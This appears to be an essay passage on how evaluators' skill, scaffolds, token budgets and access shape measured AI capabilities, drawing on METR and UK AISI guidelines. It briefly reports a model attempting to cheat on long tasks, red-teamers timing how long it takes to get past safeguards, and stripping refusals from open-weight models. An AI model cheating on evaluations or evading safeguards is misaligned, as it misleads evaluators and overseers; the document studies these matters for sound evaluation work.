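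The collective kind covers what evaluators currently regard as a serious failure or a fair test. In most tests, an agent that looks up the answer to a benchmark question online is cheating, though doing so would be sensible in an office. It is less clear whether an agent is cheating if it reads a public explanation of a similar puzzle and works out the rest. That depends on what other evaluators take the test to be measuring. Evaluators need the same sort of judgement to decide whether a refusal counts as a failure, or whether ten attempts are too generous. Emily's definition of a failure as something that shouldn't have happened also relies on this shared sense.

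An organisation can turn part of that shared sense into a rule, such as a ban on web searches during the test. The rule will work until evaluators change their minds about what is fair. Someone who has only the rule won't see that change coming, because they don't work among the evaluators and hear their arguments.

### Is it only a matter of cost?

In 2000, the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued that much of what people call tacit knowledge could be written down but isn't worth the effort. This could apply to evaluators' knowledge too. Suppose a guide to one model's peculiarities takes 40 hours to write and saves each reader two hours, so it needs 20 readers to break even. If the developer replaces the model after three months and only a dozen evaluators ever work on it, the guide would save at most 24 hours and isn't worth writing. The evaluators will keep what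 they know in their heads, and an interviewer may conclude that it can't be put into words. A guide to reading transcripts, which hundreds of people could use for years, would save many times the hours it took to write.

Collins's warehouseman is a case of this sort, so Collins and the economists agree about much relational knowledge. They disagree about whether enough effort would also make the rest of tacit knowledge explicit. Collins addresses a version of that idea from two management writers, Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, who described how developers of a bread-making machine studied the kneading of dough and got a machine to reproduce it. He replies that they mistook relational knowledge for all tacit knowledge.

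This reply rests on an argument that Collins takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that rules cannot contain all the rules for their own application. Thornton sets out Collins's favourite example, in which someone is asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 in the same way. She will probably write 10, 12, 14, but "in the same way" allows other answers. Even if she is told to add a 2 each time, she could obey by writing 82, 822, 8222. In a crowd of cheering supporters, the correct continuation is "who do we appreciate?" Every clarification can itself be misread, so the list of clarifications has no end. This regress concerns what a rule requires, whereas Ryle's concerned what makes someone's use of a rule intelligent.

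The same difficulty applies to the declaration METR asks for, that the evaluators know of no easy way to do much better. "Easy" is rather like "short" in the instructions for the laser. METR could define it as less than ten hours' work, but would then have to say whose ten hours, and whether they include the time spent finding out about the method. Physicists were able to replace "short" with a number once they understood inductance. Evaluators would need a comparable theory of what makes a model's performance easy to improve.

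Thornton thinks that Collins has misread Wittgenstein. People can misunderstand any instruction, but that doesn't mean anyone has misunderstood this one, and an ordinary explanation with a few examples may leave nothing out. The economists could use this objection. METR doesn't have to rule out every possible misreading of "easy", only the ones evaluators actually make, and it can find those by watching them use the guidelines. So the regress doesn't refute the economists, but it does mean that the writers of a manual can never be sure they have finished. That is a drawback, and they face it again whenever a new model gives readers a new way to go wrong.

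The economists' view predicts that, when models change every few months, evaluators will write down whatever lasts and whatever many people need, and leave the quirks of current models unwritten. It also predicts that they would write down more if the field grew or models changed more slowly, and that an employer willing to pay could get nearly all of it written down, at least for a while. The red-teaming taxonomy by Inie and colleagues fits this view quite well, since its broad strategies outlasted the particular techniques.

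It fits Collins's view too, because he expects much the same of relational knowledge. He argues that as long as a science is developing, its new experiments will go through a stage when nobody fully understands them, and people will pass on some of the skill without putting it into words. New AI models presumably go through such a stage too. An evaluator's skill at reading transcripts would also become less useful whenever a new model's transcripts looked different from the old ones.

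The two views differ mainly over standards. If Collins is right, the field's sense of a serious failure or a fair test can't be written down in a form that stays usable, however large the budget. A newcomer with an excellent guide and no colleagues might do well in her first month. By the end of the year she would be carefully testing for things that other evaluators had stopped worrying about, and she couldn't tell this from the guide.

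## How much does a model's measured ability depend on who tests it?

Unwritten skill matters to AI testing only to the extent that results change when someone else runs the test. If the newcomer's scores still matched everyone else's, her employer might not care that she no longer kept up with the field.

Scores for the same model differ between teams, sometimes by a factor of two or more, but the higher-scoring team may have had any of several advantages. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of security puzzles when one team tests it and 60% when another does. The second team might have known which tools and instructions suit this model. It might also have worked on the test for a month instead of an afternoon, had the computing budget to let the model write 20 times as much on each puzzle, or received a version from the developer that never refuses. Evaluators call all of this "better elicitation",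 but only the first advantage is a skill, so a team can get a higher score without being better at testing.

### Different scaffolds for the same model

Much of an evaluator's know-how goes into the scaffold, so comparing scaffolds is a natural way to look for its effects. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in a simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and it solved about 33% of them. The same model solved 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it.

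Only part of the 29-point difference comes from know-how. The best scaffolds typically gave the model more tools or more computing power, and they often included prompts written for this benchmark, such as separate ones for isolating the bug and for writing test cases. Some of what their builders learned from studying this benchmark would not help on another.

The advantage of a good scaffold on similar tasks later shrank. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the advantage was largest in late 2024, when the best scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal one. Newer models may need less help, but UK AISI also suggests that the benchmark was running out of hard problems, or that scaffold builders hadn't yet caught up with the latest models.

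Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, kept more things constant. GAIA is a set of tasks that require a general assistant to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace ran five models from three companies on 139 of these tasks, with three attempts at each, and registered the predictions before collecting the data. Of the three scaffolds, the first was ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater who reviews progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan before it could use any tools, then carried it out.

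The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7, which got 56% of the harder questions right with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. On the same questions, GPT-5.5's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 points. The 28-point figure excludes runs that a software defect spoiled, and counting those runs as failures halves it.

Starace expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolds. Anthropic's three models fitted this pattern on the easier questions, excluding the spoiled runs: the gaps were 25 points for the weakest model, 13 for the middle one and 3 for the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. So an evaluator can't rely on a strong model to make up for a poor scaffold, at least on hard tasks.

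Starace worked alone and switched off every model's reasoning mode, partly to control costs. A model that reasons at length before acting might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan. ReAct also had a full web browser where the other scaffolds had a search tool, and it had no text editor, so the tools may account for some of the 28-point difference. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, they scored 75.2% and 86.0% on the harder questions, about 11 points apart, and the better one was also cheaper, at $0.23 per correct answer against $0.41. With GPT-5.5 on the easier questions, they were less than a point apart. The 11-point gap is still large, given that many readers of a score will never learn which scaffold was used.

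The registered predictions also test, on a small scale, the kind of foresight that P14 claimed. Starace was right that scaffolds would make a difference of at least 10 points for some model, even on the easier questions. The prediction that the planner, actor and rater would beat ReAct on the harder questions held only for Anthropic's models. The prediction about stronger models was wrong where it mattered most. Starace also expected planning first to help with tasks that involve reading files, but only one of ten comparisons supported this, and that effect disappeared once the spoiled runs were removed.

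So a researcher who knew enough to build three scaffolds could not reliably predict which would suit which model. Four predictions by one person are weak evidence about evaluators in general. But if evaluators mostly have to choose a scaffold by trying several, a manual can tell them to do that. Starace recommends running at least one alternative, which is enough to show whether a score depends heavily on the scaffold.

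In February 2026, METR found much smaller differences when it compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. METR compared them by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It then resampled its results at random many times and counted how often each scaffold scored higher. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe, METR's somewhat more complicated scaffold, in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

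This may be partly because the companies designed these products for users who check on the agent's work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user.

METR tested only two models, and it compared scaffolds that experienced people had already refined. According to Starace, tuning scaffolds for two of the models in METR's earlier time-horizon research took two to three engineer-weeks. The comparison therefore suggests that competent teams may get similar scores, but it doesn't show how a beginner would do. METR also had preliminary results in which Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, which agrees with Starace's finding that the best scaffold depends on the model.

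### What a larger budget buys

Raising a token budget takes hardly any skill. The evaluator changes a number, and the extra tokens cost money. The evaluator also needs software for compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary, but the free testing software that UK AISI publishes now includes this as a standard option.

The token budget can have a very large effect on a model's measured ability. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), one recent model's time horizon on security tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. (UK AISI requires an 80% success rate here, rather than METR's 50%.) For the best models available, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. AI also seemed to be improving faster at the larger budget, where the trend over the previous year was about 60%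 steeper.

A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. UK AISI's clearest example is a cyber range, a practice network where an agent must carry out a long attack from start to finish, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who kept to UK AISI's earlier limit of 2.5 million would probably have recorded a failure for every model, however good her prompts were. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the five models tested on this range were still making progress near a limit of 100 million tokens.

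UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the AI security company Irregular, found that a model's success rate rises by about the same number of percentage points each time its token budget doubles, so each equal gain takes about twice as many extra tokens as the last. In its example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those figures (log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6), so each doubling adds a little over five points. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10. At that price, ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,100 per model, which is a large sum for a graduate student, though not for a government institute.

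Anyone with money can get these gains, but only if someone knows they are available. Until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed results on security tasks, because models got stuck early and didn't use it. Evaluators who had learned this from experience were right at the time, but it stopped being true with the models released around November 2025, and the more firmly evaluators had learned it, the less likely they were to check. An evaluator can check by running a few tests with a very large budget and seeing whether the success rate is still rising at the end. UK AISI has begun testing models at several budgets for this reason.

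Larger token budgets raise scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues used one scaffold for all their tests and compared each benchmark's usual budget with a much larger one. The average gain was about 12 points on both FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. Gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The average gain was 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark that evaluators already ran with large budgets. It was also 0.3 points on HealthBench, which marks medical conversations against criteria written by doctors. The usual HealthBench budget is only 16,000 tokens, but all six models had stopped improving by that point.

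HealthBench scores did rise when McFadyen and colleagues used the budget differently. They counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median. Letting a model submit several answers raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points, and replacing one long attempt with ten shorter ones raised it from 50% to 78%. But both figures count the best of several answers, and a patient can't tell which answer is best. Models often gave a good answer and then made it worse, so counting only the first or last answer lowered scores, most of all on HealthBench. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and little when feedback is weak.

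Splitting the budget can also lower a model's score. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. So besides the total, such as ten million tokens, evaluators need to state how many attempts share it, which answer counts, and whether the model learns that an answer was wrong. They can write this down in a few lines, but the next evaluator still won't know from it how to divide the budget for a model that nobody has tested yet.

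### Working time, and expert hours as a measure

In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The model scored no higher than the best public model METR had tested, but METR could not confidently say how much more it could do. A few days' work on the scaffold had already improved its results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. If a score is still rising when testers have to stop, they can't tell how much higher it would have gone, so a developer that gives outside testers only a week with a model partly determines what they find.

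UK AISI has since measured how much extra time can improve a model's results. Its staff worked for two weeks on the scaffold of a leading model, changing its instructions, its command-line tool and the way it handled long tasks. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success on security tasks rose by nearly 10 points. A team with the new scaffold could also reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a team with the old one would need.

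The 10-point gain is somewhat uncertain because the report doesn't make clear whether UK AISI measured it on the same tasks it had used for tuning. If it did, the gain on new tasks might be smaller. The experiment also changed two components together. Specialists did the two weeks of work, and a beginner might have spent that time on changes that had no effect.

UK AISI also uses working time to measure how well a model's safeguards resist misuse. It records how long an expert red-teamer takes to find a method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. In tests of biological misuse on two models released six months apart, finding such a method took 10 minutes for one model and more than 7 hours for the other, about 40 times as long.

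Some differences between experts would not affect this comparison. A red-teamer who needs twice as long for everything would take 20 minutes and 14 hours, and the second model would still look about 40 times as strong. But experts also differ in which public weaknesses they have heard of. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, whereas the 7-hour attack required a new discovery. If an equally able red-teamer had missed the public report and needed three hours to get past the first model, the second model would look only a little more than twice as strong.

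Published knowledge can also change the measure later. If somebody describes the new attack online and the developer does not block it, the next red-teamer may need 10 minutes instead of 7 hours. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its expert to develop a similar attack, but gives no figure. It acknowledges that other experts might have been faster or slower than the ones it timed for its time horizons, and the same caution applies to red-teaming times. Outsiders could learn more from expert hours if several red-teamers attacked each model and UK AISI reported the range of times and what each person already knew.

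### Access, and what developers know

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR several things that ordinary customers would not expect to get: a "railfree" version of the model, apparently without its usual restrictions; access to the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working out an answer; and a guide for outside testers on setting up OpenAI's coding scaffold. With a model that doesn't refuse, the evaluator doesn't need to find ways round refusals, and the raw chain of thought can help her see why an attempt failed.

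None of these studies measures the effect of access alone. The closest evidence is UK AISI's finding that experts got past the safeguards of models with public weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) much faster than those of well-defended closed models. Anyone who holds the weights can easily remove the model's trained refusals and turn off any separate monitoring. But UK AISI compared different models, so access was not the only difference between them.

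OpenAI's set-up guide helps in a different way, by passing on know-how. A case from the same summer shows how much this can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out unfamiliar rules by playing. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's staff were puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, which tripled when they turned on one setting that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning and another that enables compaction.

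In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, with both kinds of set-up. In the standard one, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves, it scored 62.7% for $26,000. With an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% for $19,000, so a larger budget cannot explain the higher score.

This know-how made a difference of 37 points, and it fits on one line of a settings file. It was relational in Collins's terms, because the developer knew something that the testers had not put to use, and a single post was enough to share it. OpenAI had a good reason to look for the problem, since a low score on a well-known benchmark makes its product look weak. A developer has much less reason to look for a missing setting after a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and outside evaluators may not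 know that there is one to find.

Many published tests don't use current models. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers evaluating language models, published between January 2022 and April 2026. It ranked the models with an index of general ability from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and compared each paper's models with the best one publicly available when the testing took place. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, which is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was growing by about four points a year.

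Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of testing, so the study estimated most dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a ranked model, the median gap was much smaller, at 3.52 points. The estimated dates may exaggerate the gap, or people who report dates may also choose models more carefully. Even so, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only about a fifth of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. The study did not establish why researchers used older models, though cost and lack of access are plausible reasons.

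*Frontier Lag* also illustrates how small shortcomings could compound. If nine features of a test, such as its tools, prompt and budget, each let the model show 95% of its ability, the test would show only 63% (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63). This assumes that the losses are independent, which the paper describes as a simplification. UK AISI's two weeks of scaffold work made up for a budget cut of nearly 90%, so a team strong in one component can partly compensate for weakness in another.

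### Would an expert do better with the same model?

Two evaluators using the same scaffold can give the same model very different scores. In the June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating attempts than with any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, though the higher figure is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable. A written rule can specify how to score cheating, but someone still has to judge whether the model cheated.

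A large experiment outside AI testing gives some idea of how much difference a person can make. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now well out of date, or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

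The models' knowledge got lost at two points in the conversations. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people had not told them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary information. Second, people had trouble picking out the good suggestions. Only 34% of the models' suggested conditions were right, and people's final lists were only slightly better, at 39%.

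The gap of about 60 points shows how much of a model's ability a person can fail to bring out, but it gives little evidence of how much an expert evaluator adds beyond the obvious steps. The participants were deciding what to do about an illness, and nobody had asked them to find the best the model could do. An evaluator would have pasted in the whole description, as the researchers did, but a beginner could do the same with a one-sentence instruction.

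Experts in a subject may also fail to get the best out of a model. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model made only slightly better diagnoses than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. An organisation that hires a chemist to test a model for dangerous chemical knowledge will have someone who can judge the answers, but it may need someone else to elicit them.

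None of these studies gave expert and novice evaluators the same model, time, budget and access. The experiment by Yu and colleagues came fairly close, but it relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge, which can be wrong. It was also about provoking misbehaviour, which is only part of an evaluator's job.

A proper trial would not be hard to design. Twenty experienced evaluators and 20 good programmers who had never tested a model could each spend a week building a scaffold for a newly released one. The organisers would then run all 40 scaffolds, with the same token budget, on tasks that none of the builders had seen. If the experts' scaffolds scored 20 points higher on average, there would be a strong case for examining evaluators before relying on their results. If the difference were only two points, regulators would do better to specify the budget than to restrict who does the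 testing. The spread within each group would matter too. If the experts' scores varied widely, years of experience would be a poor guide to whom to hire. The trial would take 40 working weeks, half of them from experienced evaluators, who are in short supply. That may be why these organisations have tested scaffolds and budgets instead.

The table sets out the evidence on each component and how much of it an evaluator can put in writing.

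| Component | Measured effect | Can evaluators specify it in writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | About 11 points between two scaffolds with the same tools, and up to 28 where tools also differed (Starace); no clear difference between METR's scaffolds and the developers' own (METR); 37 points from a change of set-up (ARC Prize). No measurement of expert against novice evaluators. | Partly. They can copy a finished scaffold or a setting exactly, but a manual can only tell them to try several on a new model, not which will work. |
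| Working time | Nearly 10 points from two weeks of specialists' work, which also involved know-how (UK AISI). | The hours, yes. What a good evaluator does with them, only in part. |
| Computing budget | A time horizon of 4 hours instead of 40 minutes with 20 times the tokens (UK AISI); only 0.3 points on HealthBench (McFadyen and colleagues). | Yes, if they include the number of attempts, the feedback and which answer counts. |
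| Access | No separate measurement. | Yes. They can list the model versions, records and guidance they received, if the developer lets them publish the list. |

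## What have written guides and shared tools captured?

The elicitation guidelines that METR published in March 2024 cover an evaluation from preparing the model to making a final declaration, rather than only telling evaluators to try several scaffolds. They are detailed enough to show where the written rules stop and someone has to use judgement.

### METR's procedure of 2024

METR wanted to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work by someone else, such as a thief who retrains it. Doing all that work for every evaluation would cost too much, so METR asked evaluators to do the basic work, look at the remaining failures, and judge how easily someone could fix them. Evaluators need a development set of tasks for practice and a separate test set for the final score.

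Evaluators start by training the model to follow instructions and use tools, and by giving it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model needs room to reason before it answers, a command line, and a way to manage tasks too long to take in at once. A reviewer could easily check for these, but not for METR's further advice that evaluators should ideally do "as much elicitation as possible".

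The evaluators then run the model on the development set, work out why it failed, and sort the failures into three kinds:

- A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks, and it says nothing about the model's real ability. For example, the model submits an answer without checking it, although it has plenty of its token budget left.
- A "real" failure (METR uses the quotation marks) has no obvious fix, and more work may or may not help. The model might reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
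- A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand that could do harm on others. An agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help here but could cause careless mistakes elsewhere.

Evaluators fix spurious failures even during the final test. They can repair the fault and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. With real failures, they make a "good-faith best effort" to fix them on the development set, then accept any that remain in the test. They can handle a tradeoff either way.

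The sorting can therefore change the score a great deal. Suppose an agent solves 8 of 20 test tasks and gives up on another 4 with most of its budget unused. The agent scores 60% if the evaluator calls those 4 failures spurious and counts them as successes, but 40% if she calls them real. METR's lists don't settle which score is right, because a single transcript could fit descriptions on all three: giving up with plenty of budget left is listed as spurious, giving up on an approach too easily as a tradeoff, and getting distracted from the goal as real.

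METR also gives a rule for when to stop. Evaluators can move on to the test set once they have dealt with every spurious failure and addressed either all the major types of failure or, if new types keep emerging, the top five causes. Which causes make the top five depends on how the evaluator groups the failures. An evaluator who treats "misreads web pages" as one cause will address more kinds of failure within her top five than a colleague who counts each website separately.

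After the test, the evaluators look for red flags. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on six attempts at one task, the instructions may have two plausible readings, the software may be crashing, or the agent may be making lucky guesses. It is also a red flag if success doesn't become rarer as tasks get harder. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators tuned the agent too closely to the practice tasks. METR also treats a significant drop in the total after evaluators exclude or repeat spoiled runs as evidence of gaming, since a developer may prefer a low score for dangerous abilities.

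Finally, the evaluators read every test run that fell short of the best possible score, write down why it failed, and declare that they know of no easy way to do dramatically better. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that brings a large gain within a week. Evaluators only have to vouch that no known approach would predictably do so. A newcomer who knows very few approaches could honestly say this after a poor evaluation. Ideally, METR says, another team would then try to beat the result, but it doesn't require this.

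### Does spotting a spurious failure take expertise?

When METR called the guidelines reasoned guesses, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or tested whether the three kinds of failure are natural groups. But it did claim that many spurious failures come from a model's habits, such as refusing, doing half the job, or waiting for an approval that will never come. It said attentive people who can follow complex instructions should be able to spot and correct these failures without expertise in the subject or special knowledge of the task. It also thought GPT-4, now an old model, could learn to identify them with high accuracy. If METR is right, this part of elicitation is careful clerical work that takes little craft, which matters a good deal for certification.

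The claim is plausible for obvious cases. Anyone who opened the transcripts of UK AISI's security tests would have noticed a model typing apologies into the tool for submitting flags. METR also gives some rules that a beginner could apply, such as checking whether an agent's errors all go in the same direction. If the agent always assumes tasks are easier than they are, a sentence in the prompt might correct the habit. If it is sometimes overconfident and sometimes too timid, its judgement is poor, and METR counts that as a real failure. Similarly, a failure caused by a missing fact is spurious if adding the same text to every prompt would supply the fact, as with today's date, and real if each task needs its own hint.

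But METR reported no trial in which people without expertise did the sorting. Its claim is also partly true by definition, because METR lists being easy to detect among the properties these failures should have. A failure that only an expert would notice therefore falls outside the category, and the evaluators may leave it in the score as a real failure.

The claim also doesn't cover bugs, which METR always counts as spurious. Some bugs are hard to see. For example, a task may be harder for the agent than for the people who tried it first, because they unknowingly relied on information the agent can't get. To find this bug, an evaluator has to notice something that several skilled people took for granted.

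METR's *Resources*, a summary published with the guidelines, acknowledges that evaluators will underestimate a model if they miss or misclassify fixable failures, and overestimate it if they call too many failures spurious. METR hoped that a small team already "set up and experienced" in evaluations of this kind could complete the work within a month. That estimate assumed much of the skill that a beginner would want to learn from a manual.

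In a companion protocol, METR set out to depend "as little as possible on subjective judgment calls". But it told evaluators to decide whether they had done enough by asking if another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score, which they would have to judge before any other team had tried. An organisation could hire a second team to find out, but that would add to the few million dollars METR was already allowing for one evaluation.

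### What METR does now

METR still follows the same general plan. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated through May 2026, describes how staff try a new model on a small development set, choose a scaffold, and make changes to deal with spurious failures. They then run each task in a larger test set six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. This should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because software breaks and tasks need repair. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs. The description doesn't mention tradeoffs or the rule about five causes, though METR may still use both.

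METR now does much less elicitation of its own for some reviews before a model's release. When it assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research in September 2026, it relied mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few tests over ten business days. In November METR reported that the next version, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one research task and on what Anthropic had told it.

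Evaluators doing reviews like these need to know what to ask a developer and how far to rely on the answers, but the 2024 guidelines give no advice on either. The tests may also be becoming less useful. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

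### Official checklists

In July 2025, UK AISI published an elicitation protocol that it had written after two months of standardising its teams' methods. Some of the checklist is ordinary experimental practice: choosing a baseline, deciding on the type of analysis, running a pilot study, and keeping test data out of the tuning. Staff also report negative results in a common format so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. A manager could check most of this from the records.

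The part on what UK AISI calls "elicitation craftsmanship" is looser. Researchers should fix "egregious failures", use tools appropriately, and try every prompting technique that might help. Researchers could easily disagree about which failures are egregious, and nobody can try every technique because new ones keep appearing.

UK AISI treats the more intuitive and creative elements as "evolving norms", which its staff shape as a community and a working group coordinates. This sounds like Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by taking part. The norms could also be advice that changes too quickly to be worth writing up, as the economists would expect. The economists' explanation fits slightly better with UK AISI's complaint that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. In either case, downloading the checklist doesn't give an outsider access to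 the working group.

In July 2026 NAAIMES, drawing on UK AISI's protocol, gave numbers for one of the rules. It recommends that evaluators set aside two to five tasks for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. With 100 tasks, that might mean 3, 75 and 22. One lucky success in the final set would then raise the score by about 4.5 percentage points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, because the number of tasks in each set matters more than its share. Evaluators can use standard statistics to calculate how many tasks they need, so a formula can largely replace judgement here.

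NAAIMES also wants evaluators to record every change they make to the set-up, why they made it and what effect it had, including settings they tried and discarded. Such records would contain more than the count of attempts that Collins wanted from physicists. The reasons might be the least informative part, since an evaluator who follows a hunch may have little to write except that the change seemed promising.

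Other choices depend on what the evaluation is for. NAAIMES wants every model marked the same way but not always given the same prompt, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model can do. But if an evaluator writes a separate prompt for each model, her comparison also measures how well she wrote each prompt.

How evaluators classify a refusal can depend on whether they can retrain the model. In 2024 METR classed ethical refusals as spurious because a little extra training would probably remove them. NAAIMES, writing for outside evaluators, says no method reliably avoids unintended refusals and advises evaluators to look for them in the transcripts. A developer can retrain its model but an outside evaluator often can't, so a refusal that the developer could easily fix may be a serious obstacle for the outside evaluator.

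NAAIMES leaves out red-teaming and the interpretation of results, where the practitioners interviewed said they used much of their judgement. It also leaves open which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritise. It refers readers to other guides for scaffold design, including NIST's January 2026 draft. NIST called the practices in that draft preliminary and asked readers which were already established and which were still emerging.

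### Skill stored in software

Evaluators also share what they know by building it into software. UK AISI released Inspect, its free software for running tests, in May 2024, and a companion collection now offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. According to UK AISI, the testing organisation Apollo Research gave up its own system for Inspect after a three-month trial, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR has also built its platform on Inspect. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, required anyone submitting a test to UK AISI's collection on autonomous systems to use Inspect.

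Evaluators who reuse shared code can apply advice without having read it or seen the problem it addresses. In 2024 METR suggested that an agent that submits its answers too early might do better if the scaffold showed it how many tokens it had left. When METR compared scaffolds in February 2026, it added these token counts to Claude Code and Codex before testing them.

A default setting saves the user a decision, but it also hides that decision. UK AISI points out that setting a cap on tokens or steps means implicitly assuming that a larger budget would make little difference. Users who have to enter the cap themselves may at least consider how the number was chosen.

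People who build a tool may not know everything they have put into it. In January 2026 METR moved from Vivaria, the platform it had built in 2023, to Inspect, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. Two models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in Vivaria; o3's time horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. METR concluded that "for some reason" Vivaria's scaffold had brought out slightly more of these models' ability. If so, METR's staff had built some skill into the scaffold without knowing what it was, and did not carry it over to Inspect.

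But the effect was small. The other three models showed no significant difference, and on METR's newer and larger set of tasks, o3's time horizon was almost the same in Vivaria (116 minutes) as in Inspect (119 minutes).

Teams that share software also share its mistakes. NAAIMES recommends tools like Inspect partly because they spare each team the errors it would make writing its own. But if a popular scaffold works badly with one company's models, all the teams that use it will underestimate those models in the same way, and may take their agreement as confirmation.

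UK AISI has since published an Engineering Playbook on the systems that support testing, such as secure places to run untrusted code and ways to control access to developers' models. It describes much of this work as "invisible, rarely documented", with each team starting from scratch. This was relational knowledge in Collins's sense, and UK AISI could share it once it made the effort. The playbook should help a new organisation get its tests running, but knowing what to try when a model fails is a separate skill.

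### Which idea to try next

The guides give fairly exact instructions for some stages of an evaluation, but at each stage the evaluator eventually reaches a question that they leave her to answer.

| Stage | What she can follow as written | What she has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the tasks | Keep the practice, tuning and final tasks separate (NAAIMES) | Whether the tuning tasks are enough like the final ones |
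| Repeating runs | To show that a model is below a danger threshold, repeat the tasks until the 95% confidence interval lies below it, or treat the model as above it (METR) | Where the threshold should be |
| Setting the budget | Allow at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task (METR) | Whether the model would do better with more |
| Handling failures | Fix every spurious failure, even in the final test (METR) | Whether a fix is "obvious" |
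| Stopping | Address the five main causes of failure (METR) | How to group the causes, and what counts as a "best effort" |

Phrases like "best effort" may be vague because nobody can make them more exact, or because the vagueness is convenient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the 12 companies it examined used wording such as "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Such wording may be sensible when the science is uncertain, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. A developer that tests its own model by METR's guidelines can similarly decide for itself that its best effort was good enough.

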